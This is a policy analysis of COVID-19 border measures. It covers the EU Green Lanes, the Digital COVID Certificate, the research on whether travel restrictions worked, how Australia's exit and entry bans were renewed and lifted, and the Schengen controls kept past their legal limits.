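Four days later, in its *Communication from the Commission on the implementation of the Green Lanes* (2020), the European Commission asked governments to designate the main crossings on Europe's transport network as "green lanes", where a lorry should get through within 15 minutes, including any health check. The lanes were open to all goods, because a medicine factory might depend on a shipment not classed as essential. Drivers of any nationality could use them and needed only an identity document, a driving licence and, if necessary, a standard letter from their employer. Countries were to screen drivers on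 only one side of a border and suspend weekend driving bans.

By October, 90% of the 178 crossings complied, according to the European Commission's *Upgrading the transport Green Lanes to keep the economy going* (2020). About 5% still had waits well over 15 minutes, mostly at borders between the Schengen Area and EU countries then outside it, where some queues predated the pandemic. The Commission was assessing its own scheme, and the collapse in passenger traffic probably also shortened queues. But the auditors, who criticised much else, also considered Green Lanes a major achievement.

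The scheme was only guidance, but governments followed it more closely than the Schengen Borders Code, which was binding law. They did so because they all wanted the goods, and because anyone could time a crossing to check whether it met the target. There was no similar way to check whether border controls were a "last resort", as the Code required. A mobile app recorded crossing times, so drivers could choose a faster route and officials could see where the scheme was failing.

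After a teleconference of transport ministers on 18 March, each country also named a contact in an informal network run by the Commission. The contacts reported problems at particular crossings and shared information about new national measures. The Commission credited the network with reducing unilateral responses, but countries used it less over the summer and the Commission had to relaunch it.

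The equivalent forum for border controls, the Corona Information Group, met 33 times between February and September 2020. Its members valued it but mainly used it to exchange information. Several governments introduced new controls without telling the group, although they had agreed to announce them there first. Transport officials could often solve a problem by opening another lane, whereas the home affairs officials in the group usually had no authority to reverse a minister's decision to restrict travel.

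### The EU Digital COVID Certificate

The most useful common tool for travellers was the EU Digital COVID Certificate, which showed that its holder had been vaccinated, had tested negative or had recovered from COVID-19. Officials in any EU country could verify a certificate issued in another. The EU did not adopt the law establishing the certificate until 14 June 2021 (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2022), 15 months after the first controls.

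This let governments coordinate by accepting the same proof, without first agreeing on a single entry policy. A week after the law's adoption, conditions for unvaccinated EU citizens still ranged from fairly open to quite restrictive, depending on the country.

The EU also had no specific procedure for quickly reactivating its travel tools in another emergency, according to IEU Monitoring's account of a later audit. The legal basis for the EU Digital COVID Certificate was due to expire in June 2023, and renewing it would require the EU's ordinary legislative process.

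### National discretion and common rules

In March 2020, there were practical reasons for leaving public health to national governments. Italy's outbreak was far ahead of those elsewhere. The EU had no framework for a health emergency, so a common decision might have taken weeks while infections rose. Voters would also have blamed their own ministers, rather than the Commission, if hospitals ran out of beds.

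The case for common rules is that national governments have little reason to consider how their border controls affect people in other countries. Germany's checks led to the closure of several smaller crossings on its border with Luxembourg, which also affected people in Luxembourg, most of whom had no vote in Germany. Marc Angel, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, argued that regional restrictions, including ones covering regions that straddle a border, would have been more appropriate and less intrusive than national ones. He also complained that citizens and companies were not getting correct information about the rules.

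As a compromise, EU governments agreed in October 2020 on common criteria for infection risk and a map that coloured regions green, yellow or red, while each country still decided what restrictions to impose. The agreement was not binding. By May 2021, 12 countries were still not supplying the weekly regional data that the map required, and the auditors described travel rules that summer as a patchwork.

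The Nanovic Institute's *Europe's border responses to COVID-19 in global context* is more favourable, calling Schengen's response one of the most comprehensive and consistent in the world. That description fits the common criteria better than it fits what governments did. The institute leaves open whether governments implemented the criteria consistently, and the auditors' evidence suggests that they implemented them poorly.

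By September 2021, Germany had not submitted a single follow-up report on its COVID-19 controls. National discretion can justify different restrictions in Finland and Portugal, but it cannot justify this failure to report, because a country can decide for itself and still explain its decision to the neighbours it burdens.

### Notices that nobody checks

Even unchecked notices let neighbours see which borders a country was controlling and for how long, and left a public record that auditors could later use to reconstruct events. But they did little to restrain governments. A weak justification had the same result as a strong one, and Slovenia faced no apparent consequences for sending no notice.

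The Commission could have reviewed national border controls without vetoing them. The European Commission's *Restoring freedom of movement and lifting internal border controls*, published in May 2020, noted that EU leaders' joint plan for lifting restrictions, agreed the month before, called on the Commission to keep analysing whether national measures were proportionate and to request the lifting of those that were not. Writing a short public letter to ask Germany why it was checking arrivals from Luxembourg but not from Belgium would have taken little effort. With 99 notices in a year, the Commission could have concentrated on renewals, for which governments had time to prepare a proper answer.

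The EU has since reformed the Schengen Borders Code, and in 2025 the European Commission introduced a standard template for notices. A template makes missing answers easier to spot, but someone still has to read each notice and ask for the missing information.

The EU AI Act also relies on notices between governments, but leaving one unread has wider consequences. If no one challenges a national ban on an AI system under Article 79, the ban extends to the other member states, whereas unchallenged Schengen controls stayed at the notifying country's own borders.

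## Checking whether border restrictions worked

Researchers broadly agree that border restrictions probably delayed COVID-19 in places that closed early, while they had few infections, and did much less where the virus was already spreading. They disagree about how large the benefit was and how much of it came from border rules rather than other government measures in 2020.

### What a 90% cut in infected arrivals achieves

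Suppose a country has no infections yet, and that once the virus arrives, infections double every 4.2 days. Because every chain of local infections starts with an infected traveller, cutting infected arrivals by 90% from the start would leave the country with a tenth as many infections on any given date. Growing tenfold takes log2(10), or about 3.3, doublings, so the restriction delays the epidemic by about 14 days.

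| Cut in infected arrivals | Delay in doublings | Delay if infections double every 4.2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 4 days |
| 90% | 3.3 | 14 days |
| 99% | 6.6 | 28 days |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 42 days |

The calculation assumes that the doubling time never changes, that nobody becomes immune, that the cut applies from the first infected traveller, and that enough infected people arrive for averages to hold. The last assumption often fails in small countries. If only a few infected people arrive, their infections may die out by chance, and the country gains much more than the formula predicts.

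Border restrictions barely delay an epidemic if the virus is already spreading inside the country. Suppose 1,000 people there are infected, their number doubles every 4.2 days, and ten more infected people arrive each day. Cutting those arrivals to one a day delays the epidemic by about eight hours.

But border restrictions matter a great deal when domestic measures are making infections fall. If local infections halve every week and ten infected people arrive each day, the number of infections will settle at about 100. With one infected arrival a day, it will settle at about ten for as long as the domestic measures and border restrictions last.

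### The Wuhan travel ban

Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions*, modelled China's ban on travel out of Wuhan, which began on 23 January 2020. Their model divided the world into more than 3,200 areas around transport hubs, mostly airports, and used air and ground travel data to simulate people moving between them. They estimated a doubling time of 4.2 days.

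In the model, the ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only about three days, because travellers had already carried the virus to several other cities. The effect abroad was larger. In early February, 77% fewer infected people arrived in other countries from mainland China than would have without the ban. The number rose again in the following weeks as Shanghai, Beijing and other cities became the main sources.

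The researchers also simulated wider cuts in travel to and from mainland China. With a 90% cut and no other change, other countries would still have been detecting 35 imported cases a day by 1 March. With only a 40% cut and a 25% reduction in how easily the virus spread, they would have been detecting 26. In the simulations, a moderate travel restriction with some disease control therefore did better than a near-total restriction alone. The simulations used only the first weeks of data, and by the model's estimate China was detecting only about one infection in four.

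Fewer studies have examined Australia's ban on arrivals from China. *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Grépin, Aston and Burns, 2023) describes two. Both concluded that the ban had reduced imported cases, but one estimated that it had kept out a few hundred and the other a few thousand.

### When imported cases matter

A government considering a border closure needs to know how many of its new infections would come from abroad if the border stayed open. *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19* (Russell, Wu and colleagues, 2020) estimated this for most of the world. For an average day in May and in September 2020, it compared the number of infected travellers each country could expect if there were no travel restrictions with the number of new infections arising inside that country.

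In May 2020, at 2019 levels of travel, imported cases would have made up more than 10% of new infections in 102 of 136 countries. By September, this would have been true in only 56 of 162. At the lower travel volumes the team estimated for September, imported cases made up less than 1% of infections in 44 countries. In half of those countries, the local epidemic was also far from the tipping point between growth and decline, so a few extra cases were unlikely to change its course. The counts are very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for the 44 countries is 8 to 97.

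The change between May and September happened because the virus had spread inside more countries. A closure that was reasonable in spring could therefore have become nearly useless by autumn, even if its terms stayed the same. The estimates are least reliable for the Schengen Area, because the study used only flight data. LSHTM, the London university where the study was done, acknowledged that its risk estimates may be inaccurate for continental European countries with heavy road and rail traffic between them.

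### Comparing countries that closed with countries that did not

In *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?*, Shiraef, Friesen and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of closures using recorded cases rather than model projections. They used the COVID Border Accountability Project, a database of more than 1,000 closures that researchers had coded by hand from government policies. They matched countries that introduced a closure with similar countries that had not, accounting for wealth, age, testing, domestic lockdowns and other factors. They then compared the weekly change in new cases per person two weeks after the closure. The data covered 185 countries and territories from January 2020 to April 2021.

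The study found no evidence that border closures worked. Domestic lockdowns lowered the outcome by 0.67 on the study's adjusted scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.11). After bans on all foreigners, the outcome rose by an estimated 0.21, with an interval from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.70. The estimated change after partial closures was close to zero. Island countries did no better, which surprised the researchers.

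This result is weaker evidence against Australia's closure than it looks. The study followed each country for only five weeks after a closure. A country that closes with few infections and keeps them low for a year has little growth to slow in those weeks, so the study would miss most of the benefit. Good comparisons were also scarce, since 60% of the closures that barred foreigners but exempted citizens, as Australia's did, began in the same two weeks of March 2020. The uncertainty interval for islands was also wide enough to include a modest benefit.

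Poirier, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues (2023), in *Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission*, used a different method and reached a more favourable result. They examined whether the trend in transmission changed after 166 countries restricted travel in the first 22 weeks of the pandemic. Of the 103 complete border closures they could analyse, 41 were followed by a fall in transmission, 28 by a rise and 34 by no clear change. Bans on particular countries were followed by a fall in 12 cases, a rise in 10 and no clear change in 12. Closures that began after 21 March 2020 had worse results.

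However, Poirier and colleagues treated a closure as both a limit on travel and a signal to the public that the danger was serious. They did not try to isolate its effect, and doubted that anyone could fully separate it from the effects of other measures. Lockdowns that began in the same weeks may have caused some of the 41 successes. Even with all 41 counted as successes for closures, the researchers concluded that closures were unlikely to be the best policy for most countries.

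### What the reviews conclude

Reviewers have little confidence in this research. Cochrane's systematic review *Can international travel-related control measures contain the spread of the COVID-19 pandemic?* covered 62 studies published up to November 2020. All 31 studies of travel restrictions were modelling studies. Most predicted some benefit, but their estimates of how long restrictions would delay outbreaks ranged from less than a day to 85 days. Cochrane rated the evidence as very low certainty, meaning that the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimates.

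Piper, Hollmann and colleagues (2024) updated the evidence for Canada's public health agency in *Effectiveness of border closures/travel restrictions, screening and/or quarantine*, bringing the total to 109 studies, mostly based on real data. They still rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Early and strict measures tended to work best, and restrictions became less effective as the virus became established locally. None of the 16 studies they added examined border closures alone, because governments had nearly always combined them with testing, quarantine or domestic restrictions.

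The evidence for quarantine is stronger than the evidence for travel bans. Grépin and colleagues found that quarantine was the most effective single border measure in the studies they reviewed, especially when it was long, compulsory and combined with testing. *Mathematical modeling of public health policy for international travelers* models Thailand's reopening and estimates that a 14-day quarantine reduced the number of infected travellers who got through by 94%. By the calculation above, quarantine that still lets travellers enter is then about as effective as turning away more than nine in ten of them.

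### Why Australia and the Schengen Area differed

Australia combined a travel ban with hotel quarantine. If a ban removes 90% of infected arrivals and quarantine catches 94% of the rest, only 0.6% of the original number reach the community. That would delay a growing epidemic by about a month. Australia gained much more time because lockdowns and contact tracing were also reducing local infections, so each imported case mattered. Most of its early cases were people infected abroad, which made the border an obvious place to act. The ban also kept arrivals few enough to quarantine in hotels.

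The Schengen countries started from a worse position. The virus was already spreading in much of Europe when they restored border controls. Governments could not stop lorry drivers and cross-border workers without cutting off supplies and staff, and travellers could sometimes drive round a control. An older model of Hong Kong, described in *Lessons from past pandemics*, gives some idea of how much an open land route weakens travel restrictions. Cutting air travel from infected regions by 99% would have delayed the 2009 influenza peak by up to two weeks, while restricting land travel as well would have delayed it by about three and a half weeks. Neither would have reduced the size of the epidemic by more than 10%.

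On 26 May 2020, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) advised against border closures. Its *Considerations for travel-related measures to reduce spread of COVID-19 in the EU/EEA* (2020) explained that closures could delay a virus's arrival only if they were almost complete and came early, which was feasible for places such as small, isolated island nations. ECDC relied mainly on models of influenza, as Australia's planners had when they advised against border measures before the pandemic. But it also warned that travel could become important again once some countries had very few infections and others still had many. By that reasoning, a country that had suppressed the virus over the summer had a better case for border checks than it had in March.

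Later evidence from Europe is mixed. Grépin and colleagues cite a genetic study which found that Switzerland's strictest border measures reduced the number of virus lineages arriving from abroad by 86 to 98%. Partial controls could evidently stop many introductions, but this did not greatly reduce infections once the virus was spreading at home. *Health Outcomes in EU Cross-Border Regions*, a review of research on border areas, reports that during the second wave, infection rates on the two sides of the Czech-German border converged after a lag, while those on the two sides of the Belgian-German border remained different. The review attributes this lasting difference to containment measures, which included much more than passport checks.

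*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends, in 193 countries during 2020 and 2021. Among the 39 island countries that had barred arrivals from all regions or closed completely, those that did so for longer had markedly fewer excess deaths. Among 120 non-island countries, the length of the closure made no clear difference. Australia and New Zealand kept these restrictions for a median of 650 days. The median in Western Europe was zero, although the measure does not count Schengen border checks as closures.

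How quickly a country closed its borders was unrelated to its death rate, even among islands, whereas most other research emphasizes speed. One explanation may be that the measure counts a country as closed only once it bars everyone, so it misses earlier bans on travel from China and other single countries.

The link between long closures and fewer deaths on islands also weakened, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers adjusted for government corruption in the 19 islands with data. Well-run governments may have kept their borders closed longer and also done many other things better.

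### Lives saved, costs and the missing comparison

Defenders of the closures can point to the five countries that Boyd and colleagues classify as having tried to exclude or eliminate the virus: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. After adjustment for age, these countries had 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected over the two years, while all other countries averaged 167 more. Delaying the epidemic was especially valuable because vaccines became available in the meantime. A country that postpones an epidemic by a month without preparing mostly delays the deaths, but in 2021 Australia vaccinated most of its people before they were exposed to the virus.

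Comparing the five with all other countries makes their results look better than they should, since many of the others are poor and had weak health systems. Western Europe averaged 27 excess deaths per 100,000, and most countries there did not close to all foreigners. The gap is still large, but the two groups also differed in policies other than border closures. International travel also collapsed everywhere in 2020, so Australia would have had far fewer visitors even with an open border.

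The harms are just as hard to attribute to border closures. Grépin and colleagues consider border measures among the most economically costly responses to the pandemic and suggest that cheaper ones, such as masks, may have worked at least as well. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border closures and economic growth, although among rich non-island countries, those with long closures grew less than those with short ones. Growth figures also leave out much of what people objected to, such as missing a parent's funeral.

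Australia's government-commissioned inquiry took a middle position in 2024. Its report, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, concluded that buying time had suppressed the first wave, saved lives and protected hospitals, and it counted the border closure among the decisions that had protected Australians. But it also found that the government should have moved from precaution to evidence-based decisions once it understood the virus better. In parts of the response, even small numbers of cases were still treated as unacceptable, without enough thought for the wider harms.

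The inquiry's report estimated that Australia would have had 15 to 46 times as many deaths at the rates of comparable countries, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2024), which attacked the report for being too critical of lockdowns. That estimate covers the whole response and doesn't measure the effect of the border restrictions separately. The article also quotes the inquiry's complaint that nobody had monitored whether the measures remained proportionate. Officials had judged lockdowns and similar rules by total case numbers, so they could not tell which rules were working.

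Australia could have tested its border policy better with information it already had. It knew from tests in quarantine how many arrivals were infected, and it counted local infections every day. Comparing the two each month, much as Russell and colleagues did for the whole world, would have shown ministers whether infected travellers could still make much difference to the epidemic at home, though not how many lives the closure had saved.

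## Lifting a ban: Australia from 2020 to 2022

Australia's exit ban lasted 586 days for vaccinated people and 754 days in all. The government renewed the emergency declaration that authorized the ban eight times, and for the first 16 months it set no measurable condition for lifting the ban. In August 2021 it adopted one based on vaccination rates, and less than three months later it let vaccinated people leave freely.

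### Renewing the emergency

The exit ban lasted as long as the human biosecurity emergency it depended on. Section 476 of the Biosecurity Act lets the Governor-General extend an emergency by up to three months at a time, as often as needed, if the health minister is satisfied that the threat or harm continues and that the extension is necessary to control the disease.

Official sources give different end dates for the first period. ANAO gives 17 May 2020, but the declaration the Australian Government registered on 18 March ran for three months, to the end of 17 June, and the government confirmed that date when it explained the first extension. ANAO's date also conflicts with the Act, because the first extension ran to 17 September and would have lasted four months from 17 May, longer than the Act allows.

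The table lists the renewals, six of which came by September 2021. The last column gives ANAO's findings on the expert advice about the exit ban. ANAO's audit ended before the last two renewals.

| Renewal registered | Emergency extended to | Health grounds given for the exit ban |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2020 | 17 September 2020 | Expert committee reviewing the ban every four weeks |
| 3 September 2020 | 17 December 2020 | None |
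| 10 December 2020 | 17 March 2021 | None |
| 2 March 2021 | 17 June 2021 | None |
| 10 June 2021 | 17 September 2021 | Pressure on quarantine and health services |
| 2 September 2021 | 17 December 2021 | Same as in June |
| 10 December 2021 | 17 February 2022 | — |
| 11 February 2022 | 17 April 2022 | — |

Each renewal of the emergency declaration changed only the end date. In February 2022, the version on the Australian Government's register still listed the reasons from March 2020, including the lack of a vaccine just before the emergency began.

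The reasoning was also partly circular. The government justified the first extension partly as a way to keep the existing bans in force, and the exit ban stayed in force because the government extended the emergency. A separate expiry date for the exit ban would have required the minister to consider the ban itself. The cruise ship ban had one at first, 15 June 2020. In March, May and August 2020, the chief medical officer advised the minister specifically on whether to continue that ban. The government later tied it to the emergency as well.

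### How expert review thinned out

From April to June 2020, AHPPC, the committee of chief health officers, reviewed the exit ban every four weeks. In June it advised that the risk from abroad had not changed substantially and suggested that regular reviews were no longer needed. In August the government noted that AHPPC would tell ministers when the risk of international travel had become "acceptably low", a term that had no definition. After that, the committee had no fixed date for reviewing the ban again.

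When the government considered renewing the emergency in September and December 2020 and in February 2021, the chief medical officer advised that an extension was necessary to support the existing bans. He didn't say why public health still required the bans. In late May 2021 he finally justified the exit ban by saying that people who left would soon want to return, and would compete for flights and quarantine rooms with Australians who had been stranded for longer.

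That argument was reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable in September 2020, when thousands of Australians were already waiting to come home. The grounds were therefore probably missing more because of careless procedure than because there were no reasons. But a minister who isn't given the reasons cannot notice when they stop applying. Hunt (2021) justified the September 2021 renewal by citing AHPPC's view that the international situation posed an "unacceptable risk to public health". Travellers could not tell from this how much longer the ban would last.

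The general entry ban had no legal instrument to renew, but ministers adjusted it more often than the exit ban. In June 2020 they agreed to ease border restrictions gradually to help the economy recover, and Home Affairs suggested starting with groups such as Pacific workers, students and investors. Farms and universities wanted the workers and students admitted. People who wanted to visit family abroad had no comparable lobby, although business travellers obtained an exemption from the exit ban that September.

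### Risk indicators that changed nothing

Australia regularly published risk indicators during the pandemic. The Australian National Audit Office found that neither of the two main sets had led to any change in the travel restrictions by the end of June 2021. The design of the indicators partly explains this.

From May to September 2020, the health department published fortnightly ratings of green, amber or red. The travel indicators changed over time. One required at least 95% of travellers to take a test late in their quarantine, and no recent community infections that came from travellers. Another covered whether every state had the staff and rooms to manage hotel quarantine. These indicators measured how well quarantine was working, so a good score was as much a reason to keep the quarantine system as to relax it.

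The second set, a weekly chart called the Common Operating Picture, began in August 2020. Only one of its 20 indicators concerned international travel. From February 2021, this indicator was the share of recent air arrivals who were infected. It was green below 1%, amber from 1% to 2% and red above 2%. Green meant "maintain, monitor and report", amber meant targeted adjustments, and red meant a "harder, wider, different response". No colour meant loosening restrictions, so the indicator could have stayed green for a year without triggering a review of the ban.

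A separate process could have loosened the rules. From November 2020, the foreign affairs department chose countries that might qualify for quarantine-free travel. The health department assessed how widely the virus was spreading in each and how well its government could detect and manage cases, and the chief medical officer approved the result. By June 2021 he had approved 16 assessments, but only New Zealand was rated low risk. Australia had opened to New Zealand before the process existed, so the assessments had added no new countries.

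### The national plan of August 2021

On 6 August 2021, federal and state leaders agreed on a plan with an exit criterion that anyone could check. The Australian Government's *National Plan to transition Australia's National COVID-19 Response* (2021) had four phases, and a state would enter Phase B or C once both the national average and its own vaccination rate had reached the threshold for that phase. Only 21.3% of people aged 16 and over were fully vaccinated when the leaders agreed to the plan (Morrison, *National Cabinet Statement*).

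| Phase | Fully vaccinated, aged 16 and over | What could change at the border |
|---|---|---|
| A | No threshold | Border stays closed; lower arrival caps; trials of home quarantine |
| B | About 70% | Previous caps return for unvaccinated Australians, with larger ones for the vaccinated; limited entry for students and economic visa holders |
| C | At least 80% | Vaccinated Australians leave freely and return without caps; gradual reopening to safe countries |
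| D | No threshold | Vaccinated people enter without caps or quarantine; unvaccinated people enter without caps but take tests |

The thresholds drew on the Doherty Institute's *Doherty Modelling Report* (2021), which simulated the spread of the Delta variant through the whole population at different levels of vaccination. Its main measure was transmission potential, roughly the number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows if this number is above 1. The modellers started from 3.6, based on conditions in New South Wales in March 2021, when there were few restrictions. If the oldest people were vaccinated first, the number would fall to 2.1 at 50% coverage, 1.7 at 60%, 1.5 at 70% and 1.3 at 80%.

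Vaccination alone would therefore not stop the virus at any of these levels. The modellers concluded that at 70%, light restrictions and effective contact tracing would probably make strict lockdowns unnecessary, but at 50% or 60% the country would probably need long, strict lockdowns. Choosing 70% as the threshold was a judgement, informed by a model, about which restrictions people could live with.

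The model was less informative about the border. It was built to set the threshold for Phase B and simulated outbreaks that had already begun inside Australia, so it could not be used to estimate how many infected travellers the country could safely admit. The institute also warned that new variants and waning immunity would make decisions about Phases C and D less certain. If a variant halved the vaccines' effectiveness, transmission potential would still be 2.0 at 80% coverage, and the institute said governments would have to reconsider the targets.

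Omicron, which partly evaded the vaccines, emerged within a month of the November reopening. The government paused arrivals from several African countries but did not close the border again. This was consistent with the plan, which said only that each phase "may include" the listed measures and that governments could change it.

A vaccination rate was a more practical criterion than "acceptably low" risk because officials already counted doses every day, and airlines and families could estimate when the target would be met. The modellers expected 80% coverage by 22 November at the latest. Adopting the criterion did not immediately loosen any restrictions, and on 11 August the government tightened the exit ban by removing the automatic exemption for Australians who usually lived abroad. These Australians then had to apply to leave again after a visit home.

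### The sequence of reopening

Australia first eased its restrictions for travel with New Zealand. From October 2020, people could fly from there to Australia without quarantining, and on 19 April 2021 Australia amended the exit ban to allow travel in the other direction. Outbreaks interrupted the arrangement several times.

On 1 October 2021, the government announced that it would lift the exit ban for vaccinated people in November. They could leave freely from 1 November and, according to *Recommencing quarantine-free travel from New Zealand to Australia* (Kelly, 2021), return without quarantine to states that were ready. One-way travel from New Zealand resumed around the same time. Australia reopened to skilled migrants, international students and backpackers in December, SABC News reported.

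All vaccinated visa holders, including tourists, could enter Australia from 21 February 2022. By then, more than 1.23 million people outside Australia held student, visitor or working holiday visas, according to the Australian Government's *Australia welcomes back international tourists* (2022). Unvaccinated visa holders still needed an exemption.

The exit ban, the cruise ship ban and compulsory tests before departure for Australia ended with the emergency on 17 April 2022. In *Australia's biosecurity emergency pandemic measures to end*, Hunt (2022) had announced that he would follow medical advice and let the emergency lapse, but that travellers entering or leaving Australia would still have to prove they were vaccinated, under the non-emergency provisions of the Biosecurity Act. A restriction can remain after an emergency ends if officials can move it to another legal basis.

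The last entry rules ended on 6 July. The Australian Government's *All COVID-19 border restrictions to be lifted* (2022) announced that travellers would no longer have to declare their vaccination status and that visa holders would no longer need exemptions. Smartraveller's *COVID-19-related border restrictions lifted* (2022) noted that passengers on flights to Australia still had to wear masks.

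The durations below run from the day a measure took effect to the first day without it.

| Measure | In force from | First day without it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| India travel pause | 3 May 2021 | 15 May 2021 | 12 |
| Omicron travel pause | 28 November 2021 | 15 December 2021 | 17 |
| Arrival caps, for vaccinated Australians in states that were ready | 13 July 2020 | 1 November 2021 | 476 |
| Exit ban, for vaccinated people | 25 March 2020 | 1 November 2021 | 586 |
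| Entry ban, for all vaccinated visa holders | 20 March 2020 | 21 February 2022 | 703 |
| Exit ban, for everyone | 25 March 2020 | 18 April 2022 | 754 |
| Cruise ship ban | 16 March 2020 | 18 April 2022 | 763 |
| Entry ban, for everyone | 20 March 2020 | 6 July 2022 | 838 |

### The India travel pause and the exit ban

Hunt imposed the India travel pause and the exit ban under the same section of the same Act, but the pause lasted 12 days and the ban more than two years. The pause order was set to expire at the start of 15 May 2021, a date the chief medical officer had recommended. On 6 May, the chief medical officer and Hunt advised the government that it did not need to extend the pause, and ministers agreed to restart repatriation flights. Hunt would have had to sign a new order and defend it in public to keep the pause, whereas he could keep the exit ban just by recommending an extension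 of the emergency, which also supported several other measures.

Two cases cannot prove that the expiry date ended the pause. Governments tend to set short expiry dates for measures they already expect to be short. Two weeks was a plausible time for the quarantine system to recover, whereas nobody in March 2020 could say when it would be safe to travel again. Citizens who came home during the pause also risked prison, and the pause was challenged in court within days, so ministers had other reasons to drop it.

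Australia's other measures with expiry dates ran past them by very different lengths of time. The China ban of February 2020 was meant to last 14 days, but the Australian Government extended it on 13 February and eventually replaced it with the general entry ban. The cruise ship ban outlasted its first expiry date by 22 months. The Omicron pause was due to end on 12 December 2021, and the government extended it by three days before letting it end.

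An expiry date reliably forces a decision, and that decision is more likely to be properly considered if the date applies to a single measure. The end of the emergency in April 2022 offers some support for this. The exit ban ended with the emergency, but the entry ban, which had no expiry date, continued for unvaccinated visa holders for another 11 weeks.

### Why the restrictions lasted so long

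The danger of the virus explains most of the delay until the middle of 2021. Few Australians were vaccinated, and the Doherty Institute estimated that each infected person would have infected about two others even at 50% coverage. The danger explains much less of what happened in 2022, because Omicron was then spreading widely inside Australia and a few more infected travellers could make little difference. RNZ (2022) reported that just over 1,000 unvaccinated travellers applied to enter in May 2022 and officials approved 158. Admitting the rest could hardly have strained the hospitals, although the rule presumably deterred many others from applying.

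The shortage of quarantine places fits the timing of the November reopening better. Vaccinated people could leave freely from the same day that they could return to some states without quarantine. But the shortage resulted partly from government choices. A national review in October 2020 recommended considering a national quarantine facility, and the federal government funded one at Howard Springs, near Darwin. By March 2021 it had increased its commitment from $54.7 million to $513.5 million, to raise capacity from 500 people a fortnight to 2,000, or about 1,000 a week. Arrival caps at the five main airports averaged roughly 5,400 a week. Building more quarantine places sooner would have weakened the case for the exit ban, but it would have been expensive.

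State governments strongly influenced the timing because they ran quarantine and had to deal with any outbreak. Hyde, Grafton and Kompas (2021) described how leaders were divided in August over how many people had to be vaccinated before restrictions could ease. States could also speed up reopening. On 1 October, the federal government was still planning seven days of home quarantine for vaccinated Australians. Two weeks later, in *Press Conference*, Morrison (2021) welcomed New South Wales's decision to require no quarantine. Victoria announced the same policy for fully vaccinated arrivals a week after that in *Thank You, Victoria* (Victorian Government, 2021).

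Public support probably reduced the pressure to reopen. Reason's *When COVID Authoritarianism Met Border Authoritarianism*, a review of a book by Edward Alden and Laurie Trautman, summarises their argument that governments chose travel restrictions because they were popular and fairly easy to enforce. The worst effects fell on small groups, so most voters had little reason to object. This may explain why ministers could delay reopening until November 2021, but not why they acted then.

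Fear of blame is also a plausible explanation, though the evidence is indirect. Critics of the national plan could quantify the risk of reopening. The Grattan Institute's *The Doherty modelling suggests the Government’s COVID reopening plan is reckless* cited a scenario with 290,000 cases and about 2,000 deaths in six months if governments eased restrictions at 70% vaccination and contact tracing was only partly effective. The Australia Institute's *What the Doherty Modelling really tells us about opening up* warned of up to 40,000 infections a day after reopening at 80%. Nobody could produce a similar count of the harm from keeping people apart for another three months. The plan made reopening safer for politicians because leaders from both major parties had agreed to it and could point to the modelling.

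Quarantine capacity and the states' readiness to do without quarantine seem to best explain when the exit ban ended for vaccinated people. Caution and inertia seem more likely than any measured danger to explain the restrictions that remained on unvaccinated people. The record would support a firmer answer if the chief medical officer had given his reasons for the exit ban each time it was renewed.

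## Enforcing time limits: Schengen border controls that stayed

Germany lifted its COVID-19 controls at the Austrian border on 15 June 2020, but police kept checking arrivals from Austria, as they had since September 2015, to limit irregular migration. Those checks continue in December 2026. For most of that time, EU law let a government keep such controls on its own authority for no more than six months.

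Schengen governments ended nearly all their pandemic border controls within two years. But several of the controls that began in 2015 against migration and terrorism stayed in place after the pandemic, and after both a ruling by the EU's highest court and a reform of the law.

### Pandemic controls from 2020 to 2022

The table counts the countries that gave COVID-19 as their only reason for controls, using the dates in *Member States’ notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control*. It leaves out France and Denmark, which cited the virus together with terrorism, and the checks that Slovenia and Slovakia never reported.

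| Date | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2020 | 15 | Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Iceland, Lithuania, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain, Switzerland |
| 1 July 2020 | 4 | Finland, Hungary, Lithuania, Norway |
| 1 November 2020 | 3 | Finland, Hungary, Norway |
| 18 March 2021 | 9 | Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Iceland, Norway, Portugal, Spain |
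| 1 August 2021 | 1 | Norway |
| 1 January 2022 | 1 | Finland |

The July 2020 figure is probably one too high. Hungary had given notice of controls until November, but its later report to the Commission covered only March to June. Finland ended the last controls based solely on COVID-19 on 31 January 2022, although France still listed the virus among its reasons for controls until October 2022.

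The six-month legal maximum does not explain when countries ended their COVID-19 controls. Norway kept its controls for almost 19 months without a break and Finland for 16. Most other countries stopped in June 2020, when infections had fallen and the summer holidays were about to start. They probably stopped because they no longer wanted the controls.

### How controls from 2015 passed the legal maximum

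Germany began its checks on 13 September 2015, when many people were arriving to seek asylum. Austria followed within days, and Sweden, Norway and Denmark within four months. France restored controls on 13 November for a UN climate conference in Paris. Terrorists attacked the city that evening, and in December the government continued the controls under its new state of emergency.

Stefan Salomon, a legal scholar who later challenged Austria's controls in court, traces the legal basis for most of these controls. Salomon (2025), in *What Happens After the Court of Justice Has Given its Ruling?*, describes a sequence that went as follows at the German-Austrian border:

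1. From September to November 2015, Germany used the urgent procedure, which allowed two months.
2. From November 2015 to May 2016, it used the ordinary procedure, which allowed six.
3. From May 2016 to November 2017, it relied on four recommendations from the Council of the European Union, in which national ministers meet. The Schengen Borders Code allowed this for up to two years if failures at the EU's external border endangered the whole area.
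4. On 12 November 2017, Germany went back to the ordinary procedure as if the controls were new. By March 2026 it had sent 18 consecutive notices for this border.

The Code allowed border controls to last at most two years under any procedure. The European Court of Auditors found that Denmark, Germany, France, Austria and Sweden had exceeded this limit. They either changed the legal ground every two years or claimed that a new notice started a new control instead of extending the old one. Norway did much the same, but the audit did not cover it.

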